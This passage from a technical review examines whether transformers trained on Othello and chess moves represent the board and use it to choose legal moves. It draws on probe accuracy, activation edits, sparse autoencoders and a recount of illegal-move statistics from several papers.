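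The restored answers are good evidence that the faulty tag caused many of these failures. The failures are state errors, but they happen because the model updates the state by a rule that is too crude, not because it has forgotten anything. The fix worked less well for CodeLlama when an object came back, probably because the model must also get the order of the two instructions right. The 50% for Llama in that row is based on about three cases. Both models predate 2025, and the larger one made fewer errors in all three situations.

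### Two histories that lead to the same board

Researchers can also find updating errors without reading any activations. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two tests that do this. The compression test checks that a model accepts the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. In chess, 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 and 1.Nf3 Nc6 2.e4 e5 reach the same position, so a model that tracks the board accurately should accept the same moves after both. The distinction test checks that a model accepts different continuations when two histories lead to different states.

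Checking only whether a model's next move is valid can miss serious errors. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a valid move in more than 99% of positions. It makes invalid moves only in continuations long enough to fill a column.

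They applied both tests to the two versions of OthelloGPT. They counted a network as accepting a move if it gave the move a probability above 1%. For each pair of move orders that reach the same board, they sampled 30 continuations that the network accepted after one order and checked whether it also accepted them after the other. A single disagreement gave the pair a score of zero.

They also let each network play on, replacing some of its moves with other legal moves chosen at random. The table gives the compression score and the share of games that stayed legal.

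| Training games | Compression score | No moves replaced | 1% replaced | 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 100% | 66% | 5% |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 100% | 99% | 97% |

The championship network scored 100% here when it played its own top-ranked moves, but Li, Hopkins and colleagues found that 5.17% of its top-ranked moves were illegal in positions from human games. Its own moves probably keep it in positions like those it was trained on, and replacing even a few of them with random moves leads it out of those positions.

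The compression score of zero may overstate how often the network gets the board wrong. A network trained on expert games gives low probabilities to bad moves as well as illegal ones, and the order of the opening moves may help predict how the players will continue. A legal move could therefore have a probability of 1.2% after one order and 0.8% after the other, and the pair would fail even if the network represented the board correctly both times. The replacement test doesn't have this problem, because it counts only illegal moves.

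A compression failure rules out a network that applies a faulty rule to a correct board and uses nothing else, because such a network would make the same mistakes after two histories that lead to the same board. The championship network's output must therefore depend partly on how the board came about, either because its record of the board differs or because the move history influences the output directly. An inaccurate record is plausible, since the probe results for this network had at least 9.4% of squares wrong. But Vafa and colleagues did not read the network's record of the board at the moves where games became illegal, so they cannot say how many of those moves came from state errors.

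They also trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as turns, and one of these networks shows how late an error can surface. A linear probe identified the current intersection 99% of the time, and nearly every next turn was valid. For pairs of routes that led to the same intersection with the same destination, the network scored perfectly on the compression test when only the next turn was tested, but 0.50 when full continuations were tested. The probe didn't measure the destination, which is also part of the state, so the network may have represented the position correctly but lacked other information it needed later.

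*Tracking World States with Language Models* proposes scoring a predicted chess position by how closely its legal moves match those of the true position, so a misplaced pawn that doesn't change the available moves barely lowers the score.

### Whether beliefs fail before actions

If state errors cause violations, the errors should come before the violations. Researchers can check this order in an agent, a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions. *Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026) tested an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, in three simulated environments. The agent kept a list of its beliefs, such as where an object was or whether a tool was available, and the simulator supplied the true values. The model stated these beliefs itself, so they may differ from what a probe would read in its activations.

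Song and Cai compared when beliefs "drift" with when actions "collapse". Drift begins when fewer than 60% of the beliefs are correct. They do not define action collapse clearly, and a failed action does not necessarily break a constraint. The last column below gives the remaining cases, where both presumably happened at the same step.

| Tasks | Cases | Beliefs failed first | Actions failed first | Remainder |
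|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (locations, locks, routes) | 2,210 | 49.0% | 1.3% | 49.7% |
| Procedural (tools that depend on one another) | 603 | 49.6% | 50.4% | 0% |
| All | 2,813 | 49.2% | 11.8% | 39.0% |

On average, beliefs failed 2.22 steps before actions, but the median gap was zero. Most of the apparent lead came from the spatial tasks, where the agent's accuracy often started near or below 60%, so beliefs could hardly fail after actions did.

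In the procedural tasks, the order was close to chance. That isn't evidence that the agent acted wrongly on correct beliefs, either, because, as Song and Cai point out, one mistaken belief about a required tool can make an action fail while most of the other beliefs are still right. The overall share of correct beliefs is therefore too coarse a measure, as is the whole-board error rate in Othello. A useful test would identify when an error first appeared in a belief that the failed action depended on.

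The attempt to correct the agent's beliefs doesn't settle whether more accurate beliefs lead to more success. When the agent could check the true values, 43.1% of its beliefs were correct at the end of the procedural tasks if it chose what to check in a targeted way, compared with 31.3% if it checked at regular intervals. A variant that ignored the agent's own uncertainty reached 48.8%, but it succeeded on only 8.2% of tasks, compared with 20.5% for the standard version. Each check used a step that the agent could have spent on the task, so the effect of better beliefs can't be separated from the effect of having fewer steps to act.

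### Current models

Larger models still make these errors. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, Sol and Luna. All four did well when values stayed constant or new values replaced old ones. When updates depended on old values or swapped variables, their accuracy fell to chance at input lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The fixed-depth theory doesn't fully explain this, since models that reason in writing can record intermediate states. They may skip steps or make copying errors over such lengths, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

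In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six models a chess position and a move and asked them to explain the move to an intermediate player. GPT-5.4, with access to chess software, then broke the explanations into small claims and checked them. Across 325 positions, the share of false claims was 10.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, 22.0% for GPT-5.4, 36.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 44.1% and 55.5% for two smaller Qwen3 models run with reasoning mode off. Human players agreed that most of the claims the checker flagged were wrong, but they also found errors it had missed.

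The models also made different kinds of errors. The open-weight models often put pieces on the wrong squares or suggested illegal moves. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly avoided such mistakes about the current position. Their errors tended to come in lines several moves long, which started plausibly and then stopped matching the board.

The prompt contained the full position, so a misplaced piece in the commentary is a reading error rather than a tracking error. Describing a line of future moves does require tracking, because the model has to update the board itself after each imagined move. The stronger models therefore seem to read a given position fairly well but lose track of it as they update it. When GPT-5.4 could consult chess tools while writing, its share of false claims fell from 22.0% to 9.2%. Some of that improvement must come from accurate board information, but the tools also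 supplied an engine's analysis, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of losing track.

Errors in commentary differ from illegal moves in play, and few illegal-move rates have been published for the newest models. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini and Kimi-K2, both from 2025, chose legal moves only about half the time, and that prompting for longer explanations did not consistently improve results. *Game Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which models play each other, gives them the current position and the move history. It allows three retries after an illegal move before counting the game as lost, so a model can win a game in which many of its first attempts were illegal.

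## Whether the model uses the board state that probes decode

A linear probe can decode more than 99% of Othello squares correctly from OthelloGPT's activations, but the network may not use this information to predict moves. To test whether it does, researchers edit the decoded board and check whether the predicted moves change to match.

### Flipping one disc

After Black's C4 and White's E3, the disc on D4 is black, and Black can play F2, F3, F4, F5 or F6. If D4 were white, the legal moves would be D3, F3, F4 and F5. D3 would become legal because it would flank the disc on D4, while F2 and F6 would become illegal because both need a black disc on D4 at the far end of the line.

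An experimenter can give the network this other board without changing the list of moves:

1. Run the network on C4, E3 and pause it after a chosen layer.
2. Shift the activation vector at the latest move until the probe reads D4 as "theirs" instead of "mine".
3. Let the next layer run, shift its output in the same way, and continue to the end.
4. Take the network's four most probable moves, because the edited board has four legal ones, and compare the two sets.

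With a linear probe, the shift is a single addition:

x′ = x + αp

Here x is the activation vector, p is the probe's direction for "D4 is theirs", and α sets the strength of the edit. Nanda and colleagues edited OthelloGPT this way. Li and colleagues had used a probe with a hidden layer, which offers no single direction to add. They moved the activations in small steps that made the probe's reading more like the target board B′:

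x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

In this formula, p(x) is the probe's output and L is the cross-entropy loss. The procedure resembles training a probe, except that it updates the activations and keeps the probe's weights fixed.

If the network does not use the decoded board, its top four moves will still come from the original five. If it does, D3 should appear among the top four, and F2 and F6 should drop out. The error score is the number of illegal moves among the top four plus the number of legal moves missing from them. A network that kept F6 and left out D3 would score 2.

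The table gives average scores from tests of 1,000 cases each. The "no edit" column compares the network's ordinary predictions with the edited board.

| Edit | Probe | No edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, board reachable in a legal game | With hidden layer | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, board not reachable in any legal game | With hidden layer | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc | Linear | 2.72 | 0.10 |
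| Erase a disc | Linear | 2.73 | 0.02 |

An average of 0.12 errors means that, after the edits, at least 94% of cases had no mistakes. The number of predicted moves always equals the number of legal ones, so each illegal move in the prediction displaces a legal one, and any case with a mistake has at least 2 errors.

The unreachable boards are the most convincing cases because no training game contained them, so the network can't have memorised which moves go with them. It must work out the moves from parts of the board, at least from small groups of squares.

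Li and colleagues also tested which squares a prediction depends on by editing each square in turn and recording how much the probability of the top move changed. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if the network also predicts which legal moves experts prefer.

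### Edits that the network undoes

An edit at a single layer often doesn't last. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 at layer 5, but at layer 6 the probe read its original colour again. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the original colour no longer returned. The edit doesn't change the activations at earlier moves, so later layers can use information from those moves to rebuild the original board.

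The results also depend on which layer the edits start at. Li and colleagues got their best results by editing five layers, starting with the fourth. Earlier layers don't yet represent the board reliably. If the edits start too late, the probe decodes the edited board, but the network has too few layers left to work out the new moves.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* tested edits to the network's activations one layer at a time. Suppose a game could continue with either F4 or F5. The experimenters play F5, then edit the activations so that the probe decodes the board as it would be after F4. They measure how closely the network's scores for all moves then match its scores when F4 is actually played. On average over 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two of the eight layers, they had no visible effect on the choice of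 move, although the probe was 99.5% accurate there.

The same paper trained smaller networks. Even with one layer and one attention head, a network played legal moves about 95% of the time. But editing the decoded board in one-layer networks did not change their moves to match the edited board. In a network with four layers and one head per layer, edits worked about as well as in the full-sized network.

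The one-layer result is a clear case of a network not using a board that a probe can read, at least after the point where the experimenters edited it. The edit comes after the network's only layer, so only the output step remains. That step mostly adds up weighted activations and can't check whether a row of opposing discs ends in one of the player's own. The network might still have used some information about the board inside its one layer, before the edit.

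### A second route to legal moves

In the second half of a game, OthelloGPT seems to have another way to find legal moves, one that doesn't require computing the whole board first. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the probe got the whole board right with the first layer at which the network's top moves were all legal. They read the moves at intermediate layers by applying the network's output step to each layer's activations. From around move 30, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common as the game went on.

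A network doesn't need all 64 squares to compute its legal moves, so Nanda and colleagues relaxed the test to require only that 90% of the squares be right, or only the squares that made those moves legal. The network still often computed the legal moves before its board state passed the relaxed test, which fits the idea that a cruder rule can be enough late in the game.

Flipping discs in the model's internal board state still changed its moves in this phase. In 1,000 positions after move 30, these edits lowered the average error from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may compute a rough prediction in early layers and correct it later using the board state. If so, the rough prediction could sometimes give a legal move when the board state is wrong, or an illegal one when it is right.

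The network could also keep a second copy of the board that the probes miss. Singh and colleagues looked for one by removing the probe's directions from the activations after layer 5 and training a new linear probe on what was left. The new probe was 33% accurate, no better than guessing among three classes, while the original probe reached 99.4%. This rules out a second linear copy at that point in the network, but not a nonlinear one.

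### Removing chess pieces

Karvonen tested the chess networks by deleting a piece from their internal board state. If the network was about to move the pawn on C2, Karvonen subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on C2" from the activations and left the written game unchanged. The edited network produced five moves in each of 5,000 positions. The table shows how many of these moves were legal on the real board and how many were legal on the board without the piece.

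| Network | Legal on the real board | Legal on the edited board |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, piece deleted | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, piece deleted | 81.8% | 90.4% |

Deleting a piece is an easier test than flipping an Othello disc, because most moves by other pieces are legal either way. The network could score well just by no longer moving the deleted pawn, but it did more than that. In the larger network, 92.0% of moves were legal on the edited board and 85.4% on the real one, so at least 6.6% were legal only with the pawn gone. A queen might have moved to the pawn's former square, for example. In the smaller network, at least 8.6% of moves were legal only on the edited board.

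The edits had more side effects than in Othello. In one example, deleting the C2 pawn also made the other pawns less distinct on the decoded board. Such side effects may explain some of the moves that were still illegal.

In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) repeated the test on a much larger scale. They trained a 12-layer network on 94 million Lichess games, and it chose legal moves 99.9% of the time. Their linear probes read up to 95% of squares correctly. Like Karvonen, they deleted the piece the network was most likely to move, but they measured the total probability the network assigned to legal moves instead of sampling moves.

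Davis and colleagues also controlled the size of the edit. Their formula is

x′ = x + η (‖LayerNorm(x)‖ / ‖u‖) u

where u is the chosen direction and LayerNorm is the network's standard rescaling of its activations. The fraction gives every edit a length in proportion to the activations. They set η to 0.5, because much smaller values did little and values above 5 produced nonsense.

In one example, after White's pawn moved to e4 and Black's pawn to d5, the network gave 75.8% of its probability to capturing the d5 pawn. Davis and colleagues then edited the network's board state so that Black's pawns stood on d7 and e5 instead of d5 and e7. White's e4 pawn could no longer capture or advance. The edited network gave almost no probability to moving that pawn and 76% to moving the d2 pawn.

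Across nearly 500,000 edits, the network put an average of 88.8% of its probability on moves that were legal on the board without the deleted piece. Edits using random vectors of the same length as the probe's left the network's first choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% for edits using the probe's directions. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the edit, not just its size.

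Another control added real activations from six tokens later in the same game. The model then put only 62.0% of its probability on moves legal in the later position, and 55.0% on moves legal in the original one. So even vectors taken from real activations can disrupt the model if they carry too much unrelated information.

Davis and colleagues also found that different move orders leading to the same position produce similar activations, and that the similarity grows in deeper layers. But they compared these activations with those from positions in general, and two routes to the same position usually share many moves. Comparing them with games that share as many moves but end in different positions would show more clearly whether the network represents the position or the moves that led to it.

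These results may not hold for every chess network, since Balogh and Jelasity found signs that their networks' moves depended only weakly on the decoded board.

### Edits with sparse autoencoders

Davis and colleagues compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding the concepts in a network's activations without labels. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. In its basic form, it computes

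f = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)
x̂ = W₂f + b

where f holds the strength of each feature and x̂ is the reconstructed vector. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(sum of the feature strengths)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most features to zero. Davis and colleagues used a variant that also counters the second term's tendency to make active features too weak. Their autoencoders turned 768 activations into 12,288 features, of which about 14 were active at a time.

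The features fell short of the ideal, in which one feature stands for something like "black knight on c6" and can be edited without affecting anything else. Probes trained on the features classified at most 88% of squares correctly, compared with 95% for probes trained directly on activations.

Davis and colleagues tried two kinds of edit with these features. One used the direction found by a probe on the features, translated back into activations. The other used the difference between the average features with and without a given piece on a square. With either edit, the network put about 41% of its probability on moves legal on the edited board. The figure was 41.0% with no edit, because the network put on average about 60% of its probability on its most likely move, which was illegal without the piece. These two edits therefore did almost nothing, whereas the edit that scored 88% worked.

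They suggest that the autoencoder breaks activations into parts that are convenient for reconstruction but may not match pieces and squares. Someone who had tried only the autoencoder might have concluded that the network doesn't use its board state, even though the linear edits on the same network worked.

### From a board to a list of legal moves

A network that represents the board perfectly must still compute which moves are legal. A move is legal if the new disc flanks opposing discs along at least one line, which requires several facts about that line to be true together.

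Li and colleagues saw this logic in their edits. When a move was legal along two lines, breaking one didn't remove the move from the predictions. When a line held several opposing discs, only the one next to the chosen square mattered, because turning a later disc into one of the player's own only shortens the line and the move stays legal.

A transformer has to check the squares in parallel, whereas an ordinary program could check them all with one short loop. Across all directions and line lengths, 960 patterns can make a move legal on the 60 playable squares, an average of 16 per square. The network might learn separate checks for many of these patterns, some better than others.

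Singh and colleagues used decision trees (short series of yes-or-no questions about the board) to describe MLP units, or neurons, and found many such checks among them. For example, a neuron might respond when C1 is empty, D2 is theirs and E3 is mine, which makes C1 a legal move along a diagonal.

To test whether the network relies on these neurons, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns for every playable square, one diagonal and one straight. They switched off the neurons linked to one pattern and looked at positions where only one of the two patterns made it legal to play on that square. The table leaves out the central 4×4 area and covers the other 48 squares, where the neurons were easier to separate.

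| Effect on the legal move | Its own pattern switched off | Other pattern switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |

The neurons clearly perform part of the computation that their trees describe. But in about two-thirds of cases, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must also support it.

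The damage rarely led to illegal predictions. Across all 60 squares, the share of positions in which the top moves were all legal fell from almost 100% to 99.4%. This makes sense because a missing check hides a legal move, and the network can usually play another one. A check that is too broad is more likely to cause an illegal prediction, because it supports a move that isn't legal.

### How partial rules can produce an illegal move

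Partial rules can also affect the board state that probes decode. Singh and colleagues describe a neuron, found by Lin and others in 2024, that follows this rule: if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the player who moved. The rule is correct when the move captures discs along that row, but a player may also play A4 to capture discs in another direction. If B4, C4 and D4 all belong to the opponent and the player has no disc beyond them, they don't flip, but the rule still marks them as captured. The decoded board becomes more accurate in later layers, so other parts of the network must correct most of these mistakes. Any mistake they don't correct results in a state error.

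A use failure could arise in much the same way. Suppose a neuron promotes A1 whenever A1 is empty, B1 and C1 are theirs and E1 is mine, whatever the state of D1. A1 is legal if D1 is theirs, because the line from B1 to D1 is flanked, and also if D1 is mine, because the line then ends one square earlier. The neuron is wrong only when D1 is empty. The network could then represent all 64 squares correctly and still favour an illegal move, unless other neurons counteract the error.

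If faults like this cause OthelloGPT's rare illegal moves, the mistakes should recur on the same squares and in the same patterns, and they should persist after an experimenter corrects any errors on the decoded board. Singh and colleagues tested what individual neurons do but did not trace naturally occurring illegal moves to faulty rules.

A network that runs many separate checks can still be reliable, since a perfect procedure that ran all its checks in parallel would also look like a collection of small local rules. The account explains illegal moves only if some checks are incomplete and the rest of the network doesn't make up for them. It also leaves out much of the network, including the neurons that short trees describe poorly and any computation spread over many neurons.

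### One network with two sets of rules

A network may also learn two sets of rules and apply the wrong one. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of two games, with 20 million move lists from each and no label identifying the game. One of their variants, NoMidFlip, uses ordinary Othello's rule for placing discs, but a move flips only the two outermost discs of a flanked row. After a capture of more than two discs, the same list of moves leads to different boards in the two games, and so to different legal moves.

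The network uses largely the same directions to represent both games' boards. Editing one game's board with a probe trained on the other game worked nearly as well as using a probe trained on the same game. But the network represents a square differently for each game when the two games would leave different discs on it.

Chawla and colleagues traced how the network selects between the games. The MLP in layer 4 marks the squares where the two boards differ. One attention head in layer 5 then passes this information on, and the MLP in layer 5 also contributes.

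They steered these parts in positions where the moves so far were legal in both games. Without steering, moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 48% of the probability that the model gave to moves legal in just one of the games. Steering towards ordinary Othello raised this share to 68%, and steering towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. Steering the next most relevant attention head in layer 5 had no effect.

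In a related test, they pushed the layer 5 activations towards NoMidFlip. The network shifted towards moves that fit that game, but probes decoded the NoMidFlip board with nearly the same accuracy as before, even on squares where the games' boards differ.

Switching off the parts that choose between the games had a smaller effect overall. It raised the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.01% to 1.15% and lowered the total probability on valid moves from 99.9% to 96.4%. Most positions don't depend on the choice of game, so a faulty choice could easily go unnoticed in an average over all moves.

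An illegal move of this kind would count as a use failure, because a probe could decode every square of the right game's board correctly even though the network had in effect used the other game's board to choose its move.

A second pairing, of ordinary Othello with a variant called DelFlank, produced a different kind of failure. In DelFlank, players may place a disc next to any of their own, and flanked discs disappear instead of flipping. Long move sequences that are legal in both games almost never occur in DelFlank training games. Of 20 million of these games, only about 19 would still fit both sets of rules at move 10.

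On lists that fit both ordinary Othello and DelFlank, a probe in layer 5 read the ordinary Othello board with about 99% accuracy, but the DelFlank board with only 67%. Steering at layer 5 barely changed the moves, while steering at layer 2 made the network favour moves that fit DelFlank and raised the accuracy of the DelFlank board to 77%. Here the network selects the rules of ordinary Othello early and no longer keeps an accurate DelFlank board. If the game were DelFlank, the probe would find many state errors, but the early selection of the wrong rules would have caused them.

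### What an edit can and cannot prove

A successful edit shows that shifting the activations in a certain direction can change the output. The Othello edits support a stronger claim, because the whole set of predicted moves changes to fit the new board. A direction that only promoted one move would not easily explain that change.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes stricter tests of the same idea, using models trained to write out intermediate states. The experimenters edited a state and then changed the next move. The model's next state changed to match, so it was applying the new move to the edited state rather than giving a fixed answer. The experimenters also inserted a state from a run with a different continuation, and the model followed the current move instead of copying that continuation.

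A failed edit is harder to interpret. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained the same kind of network on standard Othello and three simpler variants. In one variant, players may place a disc next to any of their own, and a move flips 0.27 discs on average, compared with 2.2 in the standard game. Probes could read the board well in every version, but each simplification made the board harder to edit, even when the legal moves still depended on the whole board.

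Brodjian and colleagues suggest that compressing a game's history into a board helps the network less when the rules are simpler. Edits that work in standard Othello therefore may not work in other tasks, even if a probe is just as accurate there.

They also tested networks that predict what an observer sees as two discs move around a flat world. Editing the activations along the directions of probes for the discs' exact positions failed, but they could set the state using a separately trained map from the true state of the world to the network's activations. So the failed edits showed only that these probes did not provide a way to control the network.

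Even a successful edit does not show whether the network's own illegal moves start with errors in the decoded board. A rough calculation suggests that most decoded errors are unlike those that edits create. In Li and colleagues' test cases, flipping one disc changed the set of legal moves by an average of 2.12 squares, counting moves gained and lost. A network with one disc wrong in this way would treat about one illegal move as legal. If it had ten moves to choose from, it would play that move about 10% of the time.

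The actual risk when the decoded board is wrong seems to be much lower, below 1% by the earlier estimate. One reason may be that sometimes only the probe is wrong. Another may be that the network's representation of a disc is sometimes uncertain and the network favors moves that don't depend on that disc, whereas an edit sets the disc to a definite state.

A direct test would take positions where the network, without intervention, makes an illegal move and the decoded board is wrong, then correct only the wrong squares in the network's internal state. If the illegal move disappeared, and equally large edits to other squares left it in place, the board error would be a likely cause of the move. If the move remained, the error would more likely lie in the network's learned rules or in a record of the board that the probe doesn't read.

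The chess network of Davis and colleagues would be a good place to try this. Most of its illegal moves came right after a pawn promotion, when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. Davis and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of promotions, which account for about one token in a thousand. The network might record the new piece incorrectly, or record it correctly but apply the wrong rules in a situation it has rarely seen. Correcting the decoded board after promotions would help distinguish these explanations.

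## How many illegal chess moves a wrong decoded board explains

Correcting the decoded board just before an illegal move would show whether a board error caused the move. Balogh and Jelasity used a simpler check that needs no editing. They looked at whether an illegal move by one of their chess networks would have been legal on the board that a probe decoded. If so, the wrong board at least accounts for the move.

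The networks played Black, and White chose legal moves that made the board decoded by the probe as wrong as possible. The table gives the share of the resulting illegal moves that would have been legal on the decoded board, for 24 networks trained on six sets of games by four methods.

| Training games | Next token | All legal moves | Next token, with probe | All legal moves, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
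| 500,000 random | 38.6% | 47.7% | 36.5% | 46.0% |
| 2 million random | 27.9% | 32.8% | 10.7% | 25.9% |
| 10 million random | 14.4% | 10.5% | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 30.5% | 51.4% | 25.8% | 57.5% |
| 8 million by chess engines | 18.1% | 12.4% | 3.4% | 18.4% |
| 16 million from Lichess | 19.3% | 9.3% | 2.3% | 14.2% |

With ordinary next-token training, a wrong decoded board explains 38.6% of illegal moves for the smallest random dataset, but only 14% to 19% for the three largest datasets. The share falls to 2% to 5% for networks trained on large datasets to predict the next token together with a probe.

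The table's caption describes these figures as the share of illegal moves that are legal on the decoded board, but the running text describes them as the share that are also illegal there. Balogh and Jelasity conclude from the low figures that most violations do not come from misleading the probe, and only the caption's description fits that conclusion. If only 14% of the illegal moves were also illegal on the decoded board, the other 86% would be legal there, and the wrong board would explain most violations.

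At face value, a wrong decoded board explains a minority of violations, and a small minority in the well-trained networks. But these figures depend heavily on how the violations were produced and counted.

### Opponents that look for illegal moves

Each network has 12 layers, a residual stream of 768 numbers and 86 million parameters. Its input is a list of moves written as pairs of squares, such as "e2e4", with one token per square. The training games have at most 150 moves, counting each player's moves separately.

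Next-token training rewards only the move played. The "all legal moves" method instead spreads the target evenly over every square that holds a movable piece, and then over every square that the chosen piece can reach. This teaches the rules more directly, because the network no longer has to use frequency to tell illegal moves from legal but bad ones. In the "with probe" versions, Balogh and Jelasity trained a linear board probe on the last layer together with the network, so that training also made the board easier to read. They trained the probe afterwards for the other networks.

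On test games, the networks with large training sets chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. That doesn't make them sound, since soundness allows no exceptions. To find counterexamples, Balogh and Jelasity started 1,000 games per network from ten-move openings in its training data. White then played the legal move a that maximised a score f(s, a), where s is the game so far, and the network replied with its most probable move. In the two main scores, M(b | s, a) is the probability that the network gives to the reply b:

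- The illegal-move oracle uses f(s, a) = the highest M(b | s, a) among all illegal replies b.
- The board-state oracle uses f(s, a) = the probe's loss on the board after a.

The illegal-move oracle tries every legal move and picks the one after which the network assigns the highest probability to an illegal reply. The board-state oracle instead picks the move after which the probe decodes the board least accurately. If the network chooses its moves using the board state that the probe decodes, moves that cause probe errors should also lead the network to make illegal moves.

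Three other opponents served for comparison. One played random legal moves, one played the legal move to which the network gave the lowest probability, and one played the legal move to which it gave the highest.

None of the 24 networks always made legal moves. The illegal-move oracle got the next-token network trained on 10 million random games to make an illegal move in 97.2% of games. The board-state oracle did so in 54.1%, fewer than the 67.3% for random moves. Because the board-state oracle did make the probe less accurate, Balogh and Jelasity take this result as a sign of a weak causal link between the decoded board and the network's moves.

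### Illegal moves and wrong endings

A success in these experiments can be either an illegal move or a wrong ending, where the network predicts that the game is over when it isn't. Balogh and Jelasity report the two separately. The next table shows both figures for the same network, the remainder that neither covers, and the average number of moves played after the opening.

| Opponent | All failures | Illegal move | Wrong ending | Remainder | Average length |
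|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move oracle | 97.2% | 44.5% | 50.2% | 2.5% | 51.5 |
| Random moves | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% | 41.6% | 106.5 |
| Board-state oracle | 54.1% | 13.4% | 38.2% | 2.5% | 43.9 |
| Least likely move | 51.6% | 25.6% | 3.7% | 22.3% | 96.7 |
| Most likely move | 17.2% | 6.0% | 9.2% | 2.0% | 46.7 |

The two kinds of failure should add up to the total, but for random moves they account for well under half of it. The remainder is large only for opponents whose games run long. A likely reason is that the split leaves out failures after move 150, the length limit of the training games, beyond which many of these networks suddenly become unreliable.

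The board-state oracle induced illegal moves in 13.4% of games, against 9.3% for random moves, even though its games were less than half as long. Per 1,000 moves played, that is about 3.1 illegal moves for the oracle and 0.9 for the random opponent. The oracle also induced more illegal moves than the random opponent in 11 of the 12 networks trained on random games, though in one case by only 0.1 percentage points. The headline contrast between 54.1% and 67.3% is therefore weak evidence about illegal moves, but they do seem to be more common in positions that the probe decodes wrongly.

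That still doesn't show that the wrong board causes the illegal moves. The opponent that plays the least likely moves doesn't use the probe, yet it drew more illegal moves from all 12 networks than the board-state oracle did. Against the network in the table, the two opponents drew illegal moves at about the same rate per move. Unfamiliar positions may cause both the probe's errors and the network's illegal moves.

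Comparing the board-state oracle with the illegal-move oracle isn't a fair test of the board's role. The illegal-move oracle searches the network's own predictions for illegal replies, so it should beat any opponent that works through an intermediate cause, even a real one. The board-state oracle is also imprecise, because it maximises the loss over all 64 squares, and most of those squares don't affect whether a particular reply is legal.

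### Recounting the violations

The split also matters for the shares in the first table, because the violations that Balogh and Jelasity checked against the decoded board may include wrong endings. The paper doesn't state this clearly, but the arithmetic makes it almost certain. With 1,000 games per network, each share must be one whole number of games divided by another. The 14.4% for the network trained on 10 million random games fits 78 out of 541, the number of games with any kind of failure. It cannot come from the 134 games with an illegal move, since 19 out of 134 is 14.2% and 20 out of 134 is 14.9%.

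The same check works for all 12 networks trained on random games. Every published share is possible as a share of all failures, but eight are impossible as shares of illegal moves alone. So the published shares almost certainly include wrong endings.

A wrong ending could be legal on the decoded board only if that board showed a finished game, which is probably rare. If no wrong ending was legal there, all 78 matches were illegal moves, and the decoded board could account for up to 78/134, or 58%, of illegal moves. The table gives the same calculation for the networks trained on next-token prediction.

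| Random training games | All failures | Illegal moves | Legal on decoded board | Published share | Highest possible share of illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 886 | 700 | 342 | 38.6% | 49% |
| 2 million | 779 | 385 | 217 | 27.9% | 56% |
| 10 million | 541 | 134 | 78 | 14.4% | 58% |
| 500,000, with probe | 816 | 660 | 298 | 36.5% | 45% |
| 2 million, with probe | 745 | 502 | 80 | 10.7% | 16% |
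| 10 million, with probe | 528 | 145 | 27 | 5.1% | 19% |

For the networks without a jointly trained probe, the highest possible share is around half at every dataset size. The fall in the published share from 38.6% to 14.4% could therefore come entirely from wrong endings, which make up more of the failures as the training set grows. At 10 million games, the highest possible share would be 49% if the 25 uncategorised failures were also illegal moves.

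Board errors explain at most half of these illegal moves and could explain far fewer. Some of the matches may be wrong endings. Others may be coincidences, which are more likely here because the board-state oracle is designed to produce decoded boards with many errors. Suppose a knight can't move because it shields its king from a bishop. If the probe misreads the bishop's square as empty, the knight can legally move on the decoded board, whatever caused the network's mistake. Balogh and Jelasity did not compare their shares with those that the same number of randomly placed errors would produce.

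The illegal moves that the decoded board doesn't explain aren't all use failures either, because most of them probably came with some state error that wouldn't have made the move legal. On ordinary test games, the probe for the 10-million-game network decodes 95.5% of squares correctly. If its errors were independent across squares, it would decode only about 5% of whole boards correctly.

The figures for the networks trained on Lichess games also come from very few cases. The published rates imply that the next-token network failed in about 57 of its 1,000 games against the board-state oracle. Its 19.3% is therefore 11 of those games, and the 2.3% for its counterpart with a jointly trained probe is a single game.

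### What the illegal moves look like

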